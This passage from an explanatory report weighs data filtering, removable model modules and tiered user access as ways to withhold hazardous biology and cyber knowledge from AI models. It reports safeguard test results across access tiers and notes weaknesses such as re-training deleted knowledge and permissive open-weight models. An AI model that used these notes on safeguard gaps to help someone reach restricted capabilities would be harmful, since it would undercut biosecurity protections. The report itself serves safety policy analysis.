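where *p* is the hazardous share of the collection, *c* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless documents that it removes by mistake.

| False alarm rate | Harmless documents removed | Harmless documents per hazardous one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 53 |
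| 1% | 9,990 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.05 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 0.1 |

The number of harmless documents removed for each hazardous one falls in proportion to the false alarm rate. Catching more hazardous documents hardly changes this ratio, because a filter that caught all 1,000 would still remove 50 harmless documents for each. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 8 percent of the pretraining documents. If the same hypothetical share of the pretraining documents were hazardous, that filter would have removed more than 80 harmless documents for each hazardous one.

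A developer with plenty of text might not miss 5 percent of it, but a filter that removes that much could remove most of the virology, because most of its false alarms are documents that resemble the hazard. Tiered access offers a way to keep those documents, if the developer can set them aside instead of deleting them.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

One way to set knowledge aside is to confine it to a removable part of the model. An early version of *Gradient Routing* (2024) steered what a model learned from 20 words related to virology, including "vaccine" and "antibodies", into a chosen group of its internal units, then deleted the group. Even after the model was retrained on virology, its error had risen much more on text about hazardous biology than on general web text.

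Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the idea into a training method:

1. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the restricted subject.
2. When a document carries that subject's label, only the reserved part learns from it.
3. When a document is clearly about something else, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
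4. Documents that nobody could label confidently train the whole model.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero to make a public version, and keeps an intact copy for trusted users.

The method tolerates labelling errors better than a filter does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled documents on the restricted subject also mostly change that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the restricted subject. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the public version learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens.

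They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology from the public version. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. The public version knew less biology than either comparison model, but more about the neighbouring subjects than the second. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's evidence that some of the harm to neighbouring science comes from imprecise filtering. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

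*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects. The model has a shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A document on virology always trains the virology module, but trains the core only some of the time. The developer can then switch each module on or off for each user. Four modules allow 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations from one training run, whereas a developer using filtering would have to train a separate model for each.

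In models with 800 million parameters, this method worked about as well as training five filtered models separately and used a fifth of the computation. It worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training data. With its modules off, their model predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model does 60 percent of the way through training. A filtered model predicted it as well as an ordinary model does 85 percent of the way through, because the filter had left in all the unlabelled text.

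The virology module, however, covers virology in general, so ordinary users would lose the whole subject, much as they would with a broad filter, and only verified virologists would keep it. Neither team tested whether a module could hold just the most hazardous part. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible, with any method, to cleanly separate a restricted subject from a wanted one that overlaps heavily with it. Both teams measured how well models predict text, not what help they give, and Roland's largest model had 5 billion parameters.

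A simpler arrangement keeps the restricted knowledge outside the model. The developer trains a filtered model for everyone and gives trusted users a search tool for a closed library of documents. O'Brien's team found that filtered models can use information on the removed subject when it appears in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of theirs. This ability makes the library useful for tiered access, though it also leaves the model open to misuse. The developer could also move a document to another tier without retraining anything, perhaps following graded levels like those proposed for biological data. However, a model may apply a supplied paper less well than a field it learned in training.

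### Who gets in

Developers have started to distinguish between users, mostly by loosening the filters around a model or restricting access to a whole model rather than by switching modules. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. In April 2026 it also introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model available only to approved customers.

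In May, OpenAI extended that model to vetted developers of defensive tools and to US government partners, as described in its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic, non-profit and government-affiliated groups can apply, as can small and medium-sized teams with clear public benefit goals. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, a vaccine initiative. Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026) reports that the government track is open to select US and allied partners.

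Anthropic's programme for biology is newer. In September 2026, its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced access to the advanced biology functions of Claude Mythos 5.1, arranged with the US government, and said scientists could soon enrol. Until then, some researchers depended on exceptions. In a call for projects on rare diseases, Anthropic said that work likely to trigger its biology filters might qualify for an exemption. Google DeepMind also plans to offer trusted access through a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

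These rules favour established institutions in rich countries. A scientist whose university has no agreement with OpenAI cannot use its special access programme. An epidemiologist in a country outside the US alliance system may be unable to use the government track, even if the next outbreak begins there. Independent researchers have the least to show a reviewer. Anthropic offers its subscription plan for scientists only through a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution. That plan does not give access to restricted biology, but a biology programme with the same condition would exclude company scientists and amateurs.

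In cybersecurity, a user's level of access can sharply change what the same model does. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the tier for defenders, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under the tier for professional attack testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Individual researchers cannot currently join that last tier, however good their record.

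Some people affected by the refusals accept them. James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called them frustrating but the right decision, in a *TIME* article that the Bulgarian news site vesti.bg summarised. The same article quotes critics who object that private companies are deciding who may use such models and say governments should decide instead.

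### Vetting, insiders and downloaded models

Tiered access fails if the wrong person passes the check. The problems Marshall and colleagues list include shared credentials, impersonation and the difficulty of verifying intentions as well as identity. Developers can check that someone works at a university far more easily than they can check what she plans to do with an answer.

Vetting also has a base-rate problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 people apply, 10 of them are dangerous, and the reviewers reject 9 of those 10 but also 1 percent of the honest applicants. They turn away about 1,000 honest people, or 111 for each dangerous one they reject, and still admit one dangerous person. Rejected applicants can at least appeal and supply references, whereas nobody appeals on behalf of a document that a filter removed by mistake.

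Trusted insiders are harder to deal with because they have real credentials. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, if a working microbiologist, might well have passed any such check. Defenders of tiered access reply that a skilled insider already has a laboratory, colleagues and a library, so a model adds less. This is fairly convincing for published knowledge, but much less so if the model can supply something the insider could not have found. Defenders also point out that verification makes misuse traceable, since the developer knows who asked what.

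Tracing requires records, which many laboratories and companies do not want a supplier to keep. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires participants to let the company retain their data to watch for misuse, but Help Net Security notes a temporary exception for organisations that Anthropic has already approved to use its leading models without data retention. Narrow permissions help where monitoring is weak. A team that studies tuberculosis does not need a module on smallpox, and withholding it limits the damage a malicious member could do.

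The checks also matter less if an unrestricted model is easy to get. Marshall and colleagues found that the least restrictive model they tested answered 95 percent of the restricted prompts by itself. They did not grade the answers, so 95 percent is an upper limit on the share of prompts for which it gave useful information. The most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight, so one company's tiers may still keep its extra capability from an attacker for a while. That protection shrinks as freely available models catch up, unless other developers adopt similar limits.

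Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer cannot put users in tiers after they have downloaded the model. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before release and offering the full model only through the developer's own servers. As with any filtered model, enough further training on the missing subject could partly restore the deleted knowledge, so deletion makes misuse harder without ruling it out. It also protects only future releases, since nobody can recall the copies that people already have.
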